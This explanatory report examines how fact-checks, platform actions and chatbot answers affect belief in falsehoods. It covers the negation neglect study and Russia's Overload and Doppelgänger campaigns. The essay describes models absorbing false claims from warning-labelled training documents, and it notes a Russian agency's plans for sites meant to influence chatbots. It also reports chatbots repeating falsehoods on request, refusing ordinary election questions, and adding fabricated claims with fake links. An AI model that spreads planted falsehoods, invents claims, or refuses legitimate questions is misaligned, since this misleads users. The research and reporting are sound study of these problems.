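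If fact-checks do help chatbots answer correctly, publishing one without promoting it is worthwhile even for an obscure fake. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 people who see the invented fake ask a chatbot about it. Without a fact-check to retrieve, the chatbot tells 150 of them that the claim is true and the rest that it is false. With one online, it tells only 25 that the claim is true. If each answer moves a person's chance of believing the claim by 10 points in the corresponding direction, the fact-check leaves 25 fewer believers. In the earlier example, promoting the correction to 2 million newcomers had the same effect, but an unpromoted fact-check introduces almost nobody to the fake.

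### Training on text marked as false

Developers first train a model on a large mixture of text (pretraining) and then adjust it on smaller, chosen sets (fine-tuning). In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents with clear warnings that their contents were false. The models mostly learned to treat the contents as true, an effect the researchers call negation neglect.

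They started with six made-up claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated varied documents that treated each claim as fact. They then added several sentences before and after each document saying the claim was false and nobody should believe it. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from China, and asked it 50 questions. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

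| What the model was given | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

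Models still came to believe the claim when warnings appeared before and after every sentence that mentioned it, and when the story was called fiction or given a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller model, belief rates stayed above 97% with the fiction and 3% labels. GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 also showed this negation neglect. By contrast, a clear "false" label lowered people's belief in experiments by Nibat and colleagues.

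The rate was 15.3% with retrieval and 88.6% with training. With the warning in its prompt, the model could mostly take it into account. But 15.3% is still about six times the rate with no documents, so retrieving a falsehood also carries some risk, even with a warning attached.

Part of the reason may be that training rewards a model for predicting each word, and most of the words in a marked document describe the event as if it happened. A model could still learn to continue such a story inside the document and deny it everywhere else. Mayne and colleagues tested this in a smaller model, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained it on the marked documents and, at the same time, on answers to 150 questions that never endorsed the claim. The model learned to do both, and predicted the documents as well as it had without the extra answers. When the researchers removed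 those answers and continued training, the belief rate climbed quickly. The model could treat the claim as false, but ordinary fine-tuning moved it back toward belief, and the researchers have not yet explained why.

Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", largely worked. The 7% in the table came from documents saying that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was not a dentist. The model denied that Holloway was a dentist when asked openly, but often wrote "dentist" when it had to fill a gap in a sentence. It had no other information about him. Thomas and Autry found that people make a similar mistake when they learn only that an unfamiliar word does not have a certain meaning.

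These results don't show that published fact-checks are teaching chatbots falsehoods. Mayne and colleagues trained each model intensively on documents about a single claim, whereas pretraining mixes any one hoax with other accounts of the same events. In a side test they left out of the paper, half the documents presented a claim as true and half denied it within the sentence itself, and belief in the more outlandish claims stayed near zero. Models trained on the Harry Potter novels also identify Harry as fictional, though plenty of other text describes him that way.

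No one has yet proved a case of negation neglect outside such experiments. Retracted scientific papers are an obvious place to look, because publishers usually leave the text online under a notice. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it. The models may also have trained on copies from before the retraction, so the tests are only weak evidence of negation neglect.

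NPR reports, however, that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers about false claims when the articles enter the training data. This finding is compatible with negation neglect, because the sentences in a fact-check usually deny the claim and explain what really happened, while the documents in *Negation Neglect* told the false story at length.

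### Writing for people and machines

It is better to write "X did not happen; Y did" than to put a warning above a retelling of X. For the fake defection video, a correction could begin: "George Freeman has not joined Reform UK. A video that appears to show Freeman announcing the move is very likely AI-made, and its background matches a video he posted in April 2020." Each of those sentences is still accurate if a chatbot retrieves it without the other. A page headed "FALSE" that then reproduces the announcement in full contains many sentences that mislead on their own.

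Giving the true account is not enough if the false story still appears at length beside it. Adding the true facts to marked documents cut the belief rate from 88.6% to 39.9%, still far above the 2.5% with no documents, and the remaining belief was highest for the most plausible claims. A politician's defection is much more plausible than a singer's Olympic gold, so the denial needs to be in the same sentence as the claim.

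This wording also works for human readers, as long as the correction mentions that a fake exists. Lists of chatbot errors need the most care. Griffin could have written "Claude Shannon never wrote a paper called 'A Short History of Searching'" and described the chatbots' summaries without pasting them in. Linking to the original conversations is riskier, because those pages may have no disclaimer.

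The evidence for this advice covers only two claims and comes from fine-tuning, and developers could address the problem themselves. But the advice takes writers almost no effort to follow, except when an article has to quote a fake at length, perhaps to explain why so many people fell for it. The writer can then attach a denial to each quotation, though this makes the prose somewhat clumsier.

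## Falsehoods made in order to be corrected

Since 2023, the people behind one pro-Russian campaign have been sending their own fakes to fact-checkers and asking whether they are real. Even if a correction convinces every reader, it can still help them by bringing the claim to a larger audience, taking up fact-checkers' time and perhaps generating press coverage they can show a sponsor.

### "Please check"

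The Finnish company CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech named the campaign Operation Overload. Others call it Matryoshka or Storm-1679. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) traced in *Operation Overload* how the operators spread a typical fake. The operators post it on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on pro-Kremlin websites. On X, one account posts the fake and another replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers with a link to it. One such account wrote 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations within a few hours. Finally, someone posing as a concerned citizen sends an email with links to the earlier posts and a subject line such as "please check". A journalist who follows the links finds the story in several places and may conclude that it is spreading on its own.

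Atanasova and colleagues analysed about 150 videos, and more than 85% of them carried the stolen logo of a Western news outlet. One, with the logo of the German broadcaster BR24, was about a fictitious Ukrainian refugee who ate fish stolen from the Berlin Aquarium.

In February 2024 a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". This is the most direct evidence that the operators want debunks, but it is a single email. They may care more about wasting fact-checkers' time, which the emails do even if nobody publishes anything. EFCSN (2024), the European network of fact-checkers, gave a third explanation, that its members are attacked this way because their work exposes liars.

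### More fakes, made faster

Between August 2023 and April 2024 the operators spread more than 250 items, and 20 organisations gave Atanasova and colleagues 221 of the emails they had received. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the follow-up report published in June 2025, counts nearly 600 items and over 700 emails since September 2024. Both periods lasted about nine months, so the number of items more than doubled. The email figures are a less reliable measure of growth because they depend on how many recipients share the emails they receive.

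AI probably explains part of the increase. The early fakes included 53 photographs of graffiti mocking Western and Ukrainian leaders, 42 of which showed signs of forgery. The forensics specialist who examined them thought a designer had drawn the graffiti and laid it over pictures of real walls, because AI tools at the time struggled with lettering. By 2025, CheckFirst described the material as often AI-generated, and WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* attributed a "content explosion" to free tools. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which covers Overload and several other campaigns, found that AI had increased their speed and scale but that the quality stayed low.

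The campaign has continued. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) documented 141 videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, fraud and addiction. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports that in September researchers found 16 videos that put altered audio over real footage of American celebrities to turn voters against the Democrats.

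### Who sees the fakes

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism and disinformation, sampled posts from about 300 of the campaign's accounts in the second quarter of 2025. The table combines ISD's findings, published in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), with CheckFirst's account of how the operators used each platform.

| Platform | Use in the campaign | Share of sampled posts the platform removed | Signs of an audience |
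|---|---|---|---|
| X | Hired networks of accounts spread the fakes | 73%, up from 20% a quarter earlier | Reposts mostly from apparent bots |
| Bluesky | Accounts posed as journalists | Over 90% | Less than one like per post |
| TikTok | Accounts posed as journalists, from late May 2025 | Over 90% | One account had nearly 300,000 views, but some had more likes than views |
| Telegram | Main distribution hub | Not in ISD's sample | Not in ISD's sample |

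ISD judged engagement from posts that were still online, so it may have missed attention that other posts drew before platforms removed them. It also left out Telegram because the posts there seem to be meant mainly for Russian speakers. Even so, few people outside Russia's own audience seem to have come across the typical fake on their own.

Atanasova and colleagues searched for coverage of about 50 of the roughly 250 fakes they had collected and found 250 articles, an average of five each. They thought the total for the whole collection would be at least two to three times higher, which would mean at least 500 to 750 articles, or an average of two to three per fake. They did not report how many fakes drew no articles, so the share that fact-checkers took up is unknown. Some stories drew dozens of articles, which suggests that others drew very few.

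Recorded Future (2024), a security company, cites the 250 articles as evidence that the operators had "moderate success". But some of those articles reached people who needed them. Ukrainian and other Eastern European fact-checkers were among the most active debunkers, and the fakes circulate first in Russian. Readers of a Ukrainian site are therefore more likely to have already seen the claim and so to be in A, the people who would see it without the correction. Most readers of a German or French debunk of the same fake are in B, the people who first hear of it from the correction.

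Atanasova and colleagues also charted posts sharing a single fake over time. The posts peaked as the fact-checks came out and then stopped, except for a few that appeared weeks later. The chart can't show whether debunking stopped the fake from spreading or the operators stopped because they had what they wanted, since the posts probably came largely from the operators' own network and so reflect their activity more than the public's interest.

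Nobody seems to have compared the reach of fakes that newsrooms debunked with the reach of fakes they ignored. The closest evidence is ISD's finding that most of the 135 items it identified in early 2025 failed to gain traction. A video falsely claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities' trips to Ukraine reached millions, even though fact-checkers debunked it. Accounts unconnected with the campaign had reposted it. The debunks may have increased or reduced its audience, but without them those millions would have had nothing to contradict the video.

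### Press clippings for the Kremlin

The best evidence that exposure can benefit a campaign's creators comes from a different campaign, Doppelgänger, which began in 2022. It cloned the websites of newspapers such as The Washington Post and Der Spiegel and planted one false story in each copy. The other links led to the real site. Researchers exposed the campaign almost at once and kept exposing it. In 2024 someone leaked about 3,000 files from one of the Russian contractors behind it, the Social Design Agency, to German and Estonian journalists.

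Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them on the Lawfare podcast (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. In some internal reports, the agency boasted of the coverage before giving any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of a promotional video made for Vladimir Putin's administration mentioned the name that Western researchers had given the campaign. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its paying client, and that anxious Western coverage helped the agency get money.

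*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of the same leak for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that others had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact and that the Social Design Agency had turned countermeasures to its advantage. *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, an essay on the study, quotes the study's summary of the Social Design Agency's attitude: "Being factchecked, debunked, denounced, is success."

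A contractor needs figures to show its client, and clicks on the cloned websites were unimpressive. A report in a major newspaper is better evidence, because it is easy to translate, comes from a source the client respects and describes the contractor as a threat. So a campaign that misled few people could still earn its makers another contract. A count of people who believe the corrected claim would leave out this harm, which comes later, when the next contract pays for more fakes.

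The files show what the agency told its client, but not whether the client paid more because of it. Rid warns that the agency claimed credit carelessly, and that some documents lack a date or an addressee, so readers have to infer whom they were meant to impress. The Kremlin might also have kept paying without any press coverage. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reports that a later leak shows the agency at work throughout 2025, with plans for 2026. The agency's survival is consistent with coverage having kept the money coming, but also with coverage having made no difference.

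It is also uncertain how much of this applies to Overload. According to Meyer, researchers at Clemson University and the Swedish study link Overload to the agency because of similar tactics, shared distribution networks and a Telegram channel named in a leaked presentation. But Rid was struck that the agency no longer seemed to try to trick journalists, which had been the main aim of Soviet disinformation. Overload emails fakes to newsrooms, which looks more like the Soviet method. It could be another of the agency's products, or the work of people who measure success differently.

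### What cheap fakes do to the sum

Checking has not sped up as much as faking. Nearly 600 items in nine months is about three per working day. If a proper check takes half a day, one organisation would need one or two people working on nothing else. If five organisations each check every item, they need about eight people between them, who then can't check anything else. The real number is lower because some of the five articles per fake were news stories repeating someone else's check, but the operators can still make a new video in much less time than it takes to check one.

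Cheap generation also means the maker doesn't have to guess which fake will work. "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win," ISD's Joseph Bodnar told The Washington Post. An operator can release all 100 and let newsrooms pick the most striking, which then reach a wider audience. The operator learns from those picks what editors find newsworthy, which may guide the next batch.

Suppose that one fake in 100 would reach 3 million people and the others 500 each. Newsrooms debunk all 100 on the first day, and each debunk reaches one in twenty of the people who would have seen the fake, plus 100,000 who would not. The debunks remove about 15,000 believers, nearly all of them from the viral fake, but they also introduce people to a false claim 10 million times. If more than about 1 in 650 of those introductions creates a believer, the debunks create more believers than they remove,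 and the newsrooms would have done better to stay silent.

Now suppose the newsrooms watch all 100 fakes and debunk only the one that spreads widely. The debunk reaches a fifth of that fake's audience and 2 million newcomers. If belief among the audience it reaches drops by the usual 10 percentage points, 60,000 people stop believing the fake, and the break-even e (the change in newcomers' belief at which harm equals good) is 3 points. The experiments on written fact-checks suggest that newcomers' belief rises by less than that, if at all, so the correction very likely does more good than harm, and it takes one check instead of 100. The tipping-point test is therefore more useful than usual against a campaign like this, as long as someone can see the fakes spreading, which is possible on X but not in private chats.

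Waiting is riskier when a small audience can do serious harm. A false accusation of murder against a candidate in a local election could change the result if a few hundred voters believed it.

### What exposure achieved

Complete silence would have given up several things that exposure made easier. X removed far more of Overload's posts in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, after repeated public reports on the campaign. ISD could not tell whether the platforms had become more aware of the campaign or the accounts had become easy for automatic filters to catch. CheckFirst was still accusing X of poor enforcement that June, while WIRED reported that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts.

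In September 2024 the US Justice Department moved against websites used for Doppelgänger and published an FBI agent's affidavit about the agency. Baker and Bengani (2026) report in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all sanctioned the agency. Germany's domestic intelligence service publicly warned about Overload in August 2026, before the state elections.

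None of this stopped the operators. CheckFirst's September 2024 update, *Operation Overload*, found that its widely distributed first report had not discouraged them. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* describes more than 8,000 political ads on Meta's platforms that were tied to the Social Design Agency and kept running after sanctions. Baker and Bengani report that the agency's leaked plans for 2026 include Wikipedia-style sites meant to influence chatbots as well as people. *Counter-FIMI*, by StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies strategic communication, assesses efforts to disrupt such operations but offers no definitive answer about when those efforts work.

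But removing an account or a website makes the operators' work harder, and a newspaper's debunk doesn't. Rid makes the same distinction and argues that the most useful exposure takes away the operators' infrastructure. Much of this exposure needs no mass audience. Researchers can send a list of accounts to a platform, and officials can warn a smeared candidate privately, much as Fineberg warned a town's opinion leaders before a bigot arrived. Rid suggests that reports on some campaigns should go only to specialists, and that major newspapers should cover a campaign only if the risk is serious.

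Public reporting may still be what makes a slow platform act. X's removals rose after more than a year of public reporting, but nobody knows whether a private list would have worked as well.

### One account of the campaign

CheckFirst advises journalists who discuss one of the fakes to explain the campaign behind it. A newsroom can go further and describe the campaign without repeating any of its claims. For the German elections, it could write: "Russian operators are posting short videos on X with the stolen logos of news outlets. The videos accuse candidates of crimes. Check the outlet's own website before believing one." This warning does not expose readers to any particular accusation, and it also covers videos that the operators have not made yet. Even if it took ten working days to write, checking 141 videos at half a day each would take about 70.

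It does less for a voter who has already seen a video about a particular candidate. For that voter, fact-checkers can publish short entries without promoting them, and organisations can reuse each other's entries. These checks are often quick because the video carries a stolen logo, so fact-checkers can easily start by finding out whether that outlet published it.

A general warning can also make people doubt real videos, as Clark and Lewandowsky's generic reminder did. A warning that describes short clips with stolen logos may do less damage because it is narrower and gives readers something to check, but an experiment would have to confirm that.

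Too many reports on the campaign bring back the original problem. Cristo's *A Week in Operations* (2026) found that Matryoshka "continued to dominate the coverage" of Russian political interference in one week that August, almost three years after it began. Weekly stories of this kind would add many entries to a spreadsheet like the Social Design Agency's. ISD recommends reporting on Overload again only if it draws notable engagement from real people, changes its tactics, or leaves enough data to reveal patterns that help platforms and users spot it. A report should also say how small the audience was, because "less than one like per post" is harder to sell to a client than "a major threat".

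## Response policies for platforms and AI developers

ISD's conditions for reporting on Operation Overload again are a threshold, a rule set in advance for when a falsehood deserves public attention. Platforms and AI developers need similar rules. They can also respond in ways that newspapers can't, because platforms can identify who has seen a post and chatbots have a record of what the user has asked. Researchers have tested a few of these responses by measuring their effects on belief or sharing. The case for the others is inferred from the sum or from evidence about something similar.

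### Three ways to decide whether to respond

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), sorts influence operations by how far they have spread, using only what outsiders can observe.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
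| Four | Beyond social media, with mainstream news outlets amplifying it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Governments tend to consider both spread and harm when deciding how to respond. *RESIST 3*, Pamment's guide for British government communicators, gives an example with three priority levels. High-priority cases pose a significant risk to the public and will probably attract media attention, so staff escalate them immediately. Medium-priority cases are trending online, could do harm if nobody challenges them and require a response. Low-priority cases have limited circulation. Staff follow them and prepare press statements, but intervention is "unnecessary or undesirable".

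The third scheme, which starts with the harm a claim could cause, was developed at the University of Westminster by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* sets out its three questions. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts? Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? Do those people have the means and motive to act? The number of believers needed depends on the harm, since one is enough for a vigilante attack but changing an election result may take thousands.

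Full Fact applied this model to 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. It found substantive potential for specific harm in 46 of them and little or none in the other 66. Eighteen of those 66 were only narrowly inaccurate, which rules them out at the model's first question. The other 48, about half of the 94 substantively false items, were unlikely to do much harm.

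### Two fakes under each scheme

Suppose the obscure fake, with its 5,000 viewers on one platform, shows a small-town mayor announcing the sale of the public park. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) describes a real example of the viral fake, a deepfake that appeared three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It drew hundreds of thousands of views within days, though Connolly won. The middle column of the table covers a version of the obscure fake that also urges people to attack the mayor's house.

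| Scheme | Fake park sale | Fake park sale with a call to attack | Fake Connolly withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout Scale | Category One | Category Six | Category Four once news outlets amplify it |
| RESIST | Low: monitor and prepare a statement | High: escalate at once | High: escalate at once |
| Harm-risk model | Little potential, since believers can do little before the council corrects them | Substantive, since one attacker is enough | Substantive, since believers might not vote or might switch candidates |

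The schemes largely agree on these fakes, but they can disagree when a fake's reach doesn't match its harm. Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026) covers a widely shared AI-made clip that appears to show Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism. The clip paraphrases what she published. It could rank fairly high on spread alone, but an assessment under the harm-risk model would probably end at the first question.

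Fakes can also do harm mainly through repetition. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) debunks a clip in which a woman argues that Sunday bells disturb Muslims. Watching it once probably changes little, but many similar clips could gradually turn viewers against Muslims. Of the 58 potential outcomes that Full Fact sorted by the size of the group affected, 39 could have affected a large part of society or all of it, for example through political attitudes or social unrest. Individual debunks are poorly suited to such slow harms, because the next clip will make the same point with a different false story. Explaining the general pattern may do more, though this is an inference.

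If a debunk counts as amplification, the Breakout Scale is a circular threshold for newsrooms. An editor who waits for Category Four is waiting for other editors to publish, and then helps to confirm the category by publishing too. A candidate's denial might even push a fake into Category Five. Nimmo designed the scale to compare operations, so it makes sense for it to count all the attention an operation gets. A newsroom deciding whether to publish should consider only how far the fake has spread without the news media. This recommendation is an inference, as is any use of the scale for a single fake. *Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) lists several alternatives, including EU DisinfoLab's Impact-Risk Index, which was developed for single hoaxes.

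The harm-risk model is the only one that fact-checkers have trialled. In 2024 Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact used it for six months to assess 100 false claims. They asked seven questions to choose which claims to check and another 14 after checking them. Two doctoral researchers who studied the trial found that the questions helped fact-checkers spot harms they had missed and drop trivial claims quickly, but that different people and organisations found it hard to apply the model consistently. The trial tested whether the questions were useful and did not establish whether the claims rated harmless did no harm.

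### The audience for the response

Each scheme describes the fake and how far it has spread, but none includes an estimate of B, the number of people who would first hear of the fake from the response. Pamment warns that "reacting may inadvertently amplify" a falsehood, but the priority levels don't depend on how many new people a reaction would reach.

Adding that estimate changes what a high rating means. Suppose 300,000 people would see the fake withdrawal, and a national news bulletin reaches a fifth of them along with a million people who would not have seen it. If the bulletin lowers belief among those 60,000 viewers by the usual 10 percentage points, 6,000 fewer people believe the claim. The break-even e, the rise in belief among the million newcomers that would cancel this gain, is 0.6 points. For a claim that only 1% of newcomers would otherwise believe, the experiments on written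 fact-checks did not rule out a rise of about 0.3 points among attentive readers and 0.7 among distracted ones. The bulletin probably does more good than harm, but by less than the rating suggests.

An election authority can more safely use what Pamment calls a counter-narrative, which promotes the facts without necessarily mentioning the falsehood. It could publish a reminder of polling day that names everyone on the ballot paper. This would tell people who have seen the fake that Connolly is still a candidate, without telling anyone else about the supposed withdrawal. That benefit is an inference, and the approach works only when the truth can be stated without an odd denial.

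Pamment's example of a successful response shows how easily a public body can leave out this comparison. A rumour spread in Britain that people selling their own second-hand belongings would have to pay tax on the proceeds. The tax authority, HMRC, answered with a post that drew more than a million views and videos that drew over 850,000 more. These figures don't show how many viewers had already heard the rumour or what they believed afterwards. Many probably had heard it, since HMRC also had to ask newspapers for corrections.

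A high threshold for public debunking can still allow fast action out of public view. After a teenager killed children in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims about the attacker spread online, and almost 4 million users saw one post on X. The first protest drew 150 people, and within five days there was unrest in ten cities. When posts seemed to break a platform's rules, British officials referred them to the company. Such referrals don't expose more people to the false claims unless the referrals themselves become news.

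### Platform responses between silence and a public debunk

Suppose a platform discovers the fake park sale after 3,000 of its 5,000 viewers have seen it. As before, one in ten people who see it without a correction believe it, and reading a correction lowers the chance of believing it by 10 percentage points. The table shows the estimated effect of each response.

| Response | Term it moves | Fewer believers | Status |
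|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | Raises P | 200 | Inferred |
| Halve its remaining audience by ranking it lower | Raises P | 100 | Partly tested: Meta's figure of 80% less sharing combines lower ranking with a label |
| Attach a correction that half the remaining viewers read | Raises a, and P if people share less | 100 | Tested, for sharing on X and for belief in experiments |
| Notify the 3,000 earlier viewers, a third of whom read the notice | Raises a | 100 | Inferred |
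| Show a panel to 500 viewers who search, half of whom read it | Raises a, and can lower e for newcomers who search | 25 | Inferred |
| Warn the mayor privately | None directly | 0 | Inferred |

For comparison, promoting a debunk to 2 million newcomers reduced the number of believers by 25. The platform can do more because it can choose whom to reach, and nearly everyone it reaches has seen the fake or soon will.

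Removal has the largest effect in the table, but it does nothing for the 3,000 people who have already seen the video. It also deletes the post where a correction could have appeared, while copies of the video may remain on other platforms. If the platform wrongly judges a video to be fake, it removes genuine evidence. In Full Fact's 2026 chatbot test, Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified footage of a real market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its check. Platforms should therefore not remove a post on an AI system's verdict alone (inferred). Ranking a post lower is easier to reverse, so it suits the hours before anyone has checked the post. Removal makes most sense for incitement and sexual deepfakes, which do harm whether or not viewers believe them.

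In Iizuka and colleagues' simulations, buying fell when only people who had seen the toilet-paper rumour passed on a denial. The closest equivalent for a platform is to notify users who saw the falsehood. Staff at a British health agency did something similar manually during a measles outbreak in the West Midlands in 2024. They learned through conversations and online monitoring which vaccine rumours were circulating in British Pakistani and Somali communities, then made videos with clinicians and gave them to community leaders, who could post them on TikTok and in WhatsApp groups. Pamment describes the campaign but does not report its effect on vaccination.

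A correction notice should begin with the truth: "The park is not for sale. A video you watched on Tuesday, which showed the mayor announcing a sale, was fake." The platform should send it only to people who watched enough of the video to take in the claim. Someone who scrolled past in half a second would first learn of the fake sale from the notice. Many users may dislike the reminder that the platform records what they watch. In private chats, the platform often can't tell who has seen a fake.

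Similarly, a search panel should appear for "mayor selling park", which suggests the person has heard the claim, but not for the mayor's name alone. Google's notices about unreliable results appeared for only a tiny share of queries, so there is plenty of room to add better-targeted panels.

A private warning doesn't by itself change how many people believe a falsehood, but it lets the target choose how to respond. Cara Hunter learned of the pornographic deepfake of her from a stranger less than three weeks before an election. WhatsApp probably couldn't have warned her earlier, but a public platform that finds such a video could remove copies, tell the person shown, and let them decide whether to make a public statement.

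### What X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube do

X relies on Community Notes, and Meta has introduced a similar system. Neither company automatically ranks a post lower for carrying a note, whereas Meta's fact-checking scheme both labels a post and ranks it lower.

Both companies also remove accounts. Full Fact investigated many AI-illustrated Facebook stories about invented acts of kindness by politicians, and Meta took down some of the most prolific accounts. The stories were flattering, so few would have met a threshold based on harm to the politician. But a single decision to remove a network of accounts can take down thousands of posts without giving any of them a new audience.

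TikTok removed most of the Overload posts that ISD sampled, and YouTube removed the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi. These two cases don't establish how consistently either company removes other fakes.

All four companies run services that the European Union's Digital Services Act classes as very large. Article 35 of the act requires such services to reduce the risks they identify, and lists marking deepfakes among the measures they may use. Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high-stakes bet on taming deepfakes* describes marking as mandatory, but a platform could argue that some other measure is enough.

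X and Meta could slow a post's spread while volunteers decide on a note, because a noted post typically gets most of its reposts before the note appears. But X displays few of the notes that volunteers propose, so slowing every post with a proposed note would mostly penalise posts that volunteers never agreed were misleading. It would also encourage groups to propose notes on their opponents' posts. A quick harm check, like the seven questions from the 2024 trial, could limit the slowdown to posts that might cause violence, illness or lost votes. This proposal is an inference, which X could test by slowing a random half of the qualifying posts.

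### How a chatbot should answer

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the mayor is selling the park has almost certainly heard the claim already, so a direct answer adds almost nothing to B, however obscure the fake is. The usual argument for silence therefore doesn't apply.

Developers have tried making chatbots decline some questions. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about the 2024 British election. By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit no longer declined any questions, according to The Decoder. Refusing avoids repeating a falsehood, but the person who asked may then search for an answer in a data void.

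A chatbot that expresses vague doubt about a false claim may do more harm than one that refuses to answer. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes an answer in which ChatGPT repeated a misleading claim and added only that "some critics" were sceptical. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which AI fact-checks raised belief in false headlines when the AI was unsure, and lowered belief in true headlines that it wrongly called false. Fact-checks written by people helped readers tell true headlines from false ones. Models have improved much since 2023, but a chatbot will still often be unsure about a fake that no one has checked.

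An AI assistant that cannot verify a claim can at least explain what the absence of evidence means. "I could not verify this" does not help the user judge the claim. "The council has not announced a sale, and it has to publish notice of one before it can go ahead" is more useful, if the council does have that duty. Nobody has tested the two answers against each other, so this recommendation is an inference.

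There is better evidence for improving the sources that AI models use. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a 0-to-1 accuracy measure. Extra reasoning added only about 0.06, while supplying selected fact-checks raised accuracy by 233% on average. In a NewsGuard test of voice assistants covered by The Decoder, Amazon's Alexa+ rejected every false claim, even when testers tried to make it repeat one. ChatGPT failed 50% of those malicious requests and Gemini 45%. Amazon attributes Alexa+'s result to its use of trusted news sources such as AP and Reuters.

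The recommendation to supply chatbots with good fact-checks has therefore been tested, at least for accuracy. It helps least with obscure fakes, such as one about a small town's park, because AP and Reuters seldom cover them. For those, a chatbot depends on the town council's website or a fact-check that hasn't been promoted.

A chatbot's answer should also stick to the claim the user asked about. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model gave the correct answer that there were no such reports. But it added the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

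A public answer has a larger audience. Full Fact notes that X users often reply to a doubtful post with "@grok is this true?", a question to X's chatbot. Anyone who opens the post can see Grok's reply, which works like an attached correction because most of those people are already looking at the fake. If X also showed these replies in the feeds of people who hadn't seen the post, some of them would encounter the falsehood for the first time. X could avoid this by showing Grok's replies only under the post (inferred).

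### When a chatbot should raise a falsehood unprompted

A chatbot that volunteers a correction can't be sure that the user has heard the claim. Let p be the share of users asking about a topic who have already seen the fake. Raising it lowers belief by d among them and changes belief by e among the rest, so it reduces the number of believers only if

p·d > (1 − p)·e

If d is 10 points and e is 0.3 points, the largest value the experiments could not rule out for attentive readers of a very implausible claim, p has to be above about 3%. If e is 1 point, the limit for a claim that 5% of newcomers would believe anyway, p has to be above about 9%. For the park sale, p is probably tiny except in the town itself. For the fake withdrawal, p could have passed 3% in Ireland in the last days before the vote.

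Even then, the chatbot may not need to mention the fake video. If someone asks who is standing for president, it can list the candidates, including Connolly. A user who has seen the video will notice the conflict and can ask about it, and the chatbot should then explain. But if someone asks why Connolly withdrew, they have shown that they believe the false claim, so the chatbot should correct it in its first sentence.

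A chatbot has more reason to volunteer a correction when a user is about to act on a falsehood without mentioning it. A person who asks how to recover money sent to a celebrity's investment scheme needs to know that the celebrity's video was probably fake, however many other users have seen it. These rules are inferences, which a developer could test by randomly varying whether the chatbot mentions a known fake and asking users a week later what they believe.

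### Marking AI output at the source

A developer can also act before anyone knows whether an image will mislead, by adding a mark that software can detect. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make their output detectable and requires deployers, the people and organisations who use the systems, to disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), these duties apply from 2 August 2026, and the code is a voluntary guide to meeting them. The code will need regular updates because marking and detection are changing quickly, and the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* provides for a review at least every two years.

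A label's large advantage over a correction is that it can appear from the first view. On X, the average post that received a note had about 41% of its views still to come when the note appeared. If the note lowers belief by 10 percentage points among those viewers, it lowers average belief across the whole audience by about 4 points. In the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain label "AI-generated" lowered belief by an amount equal to about 4 points if a fifth of viewers would otherwise believe the claim. A weak label seen by everyone could therefore reduce average belief about as much as a strong correction that arrives at the usual time.

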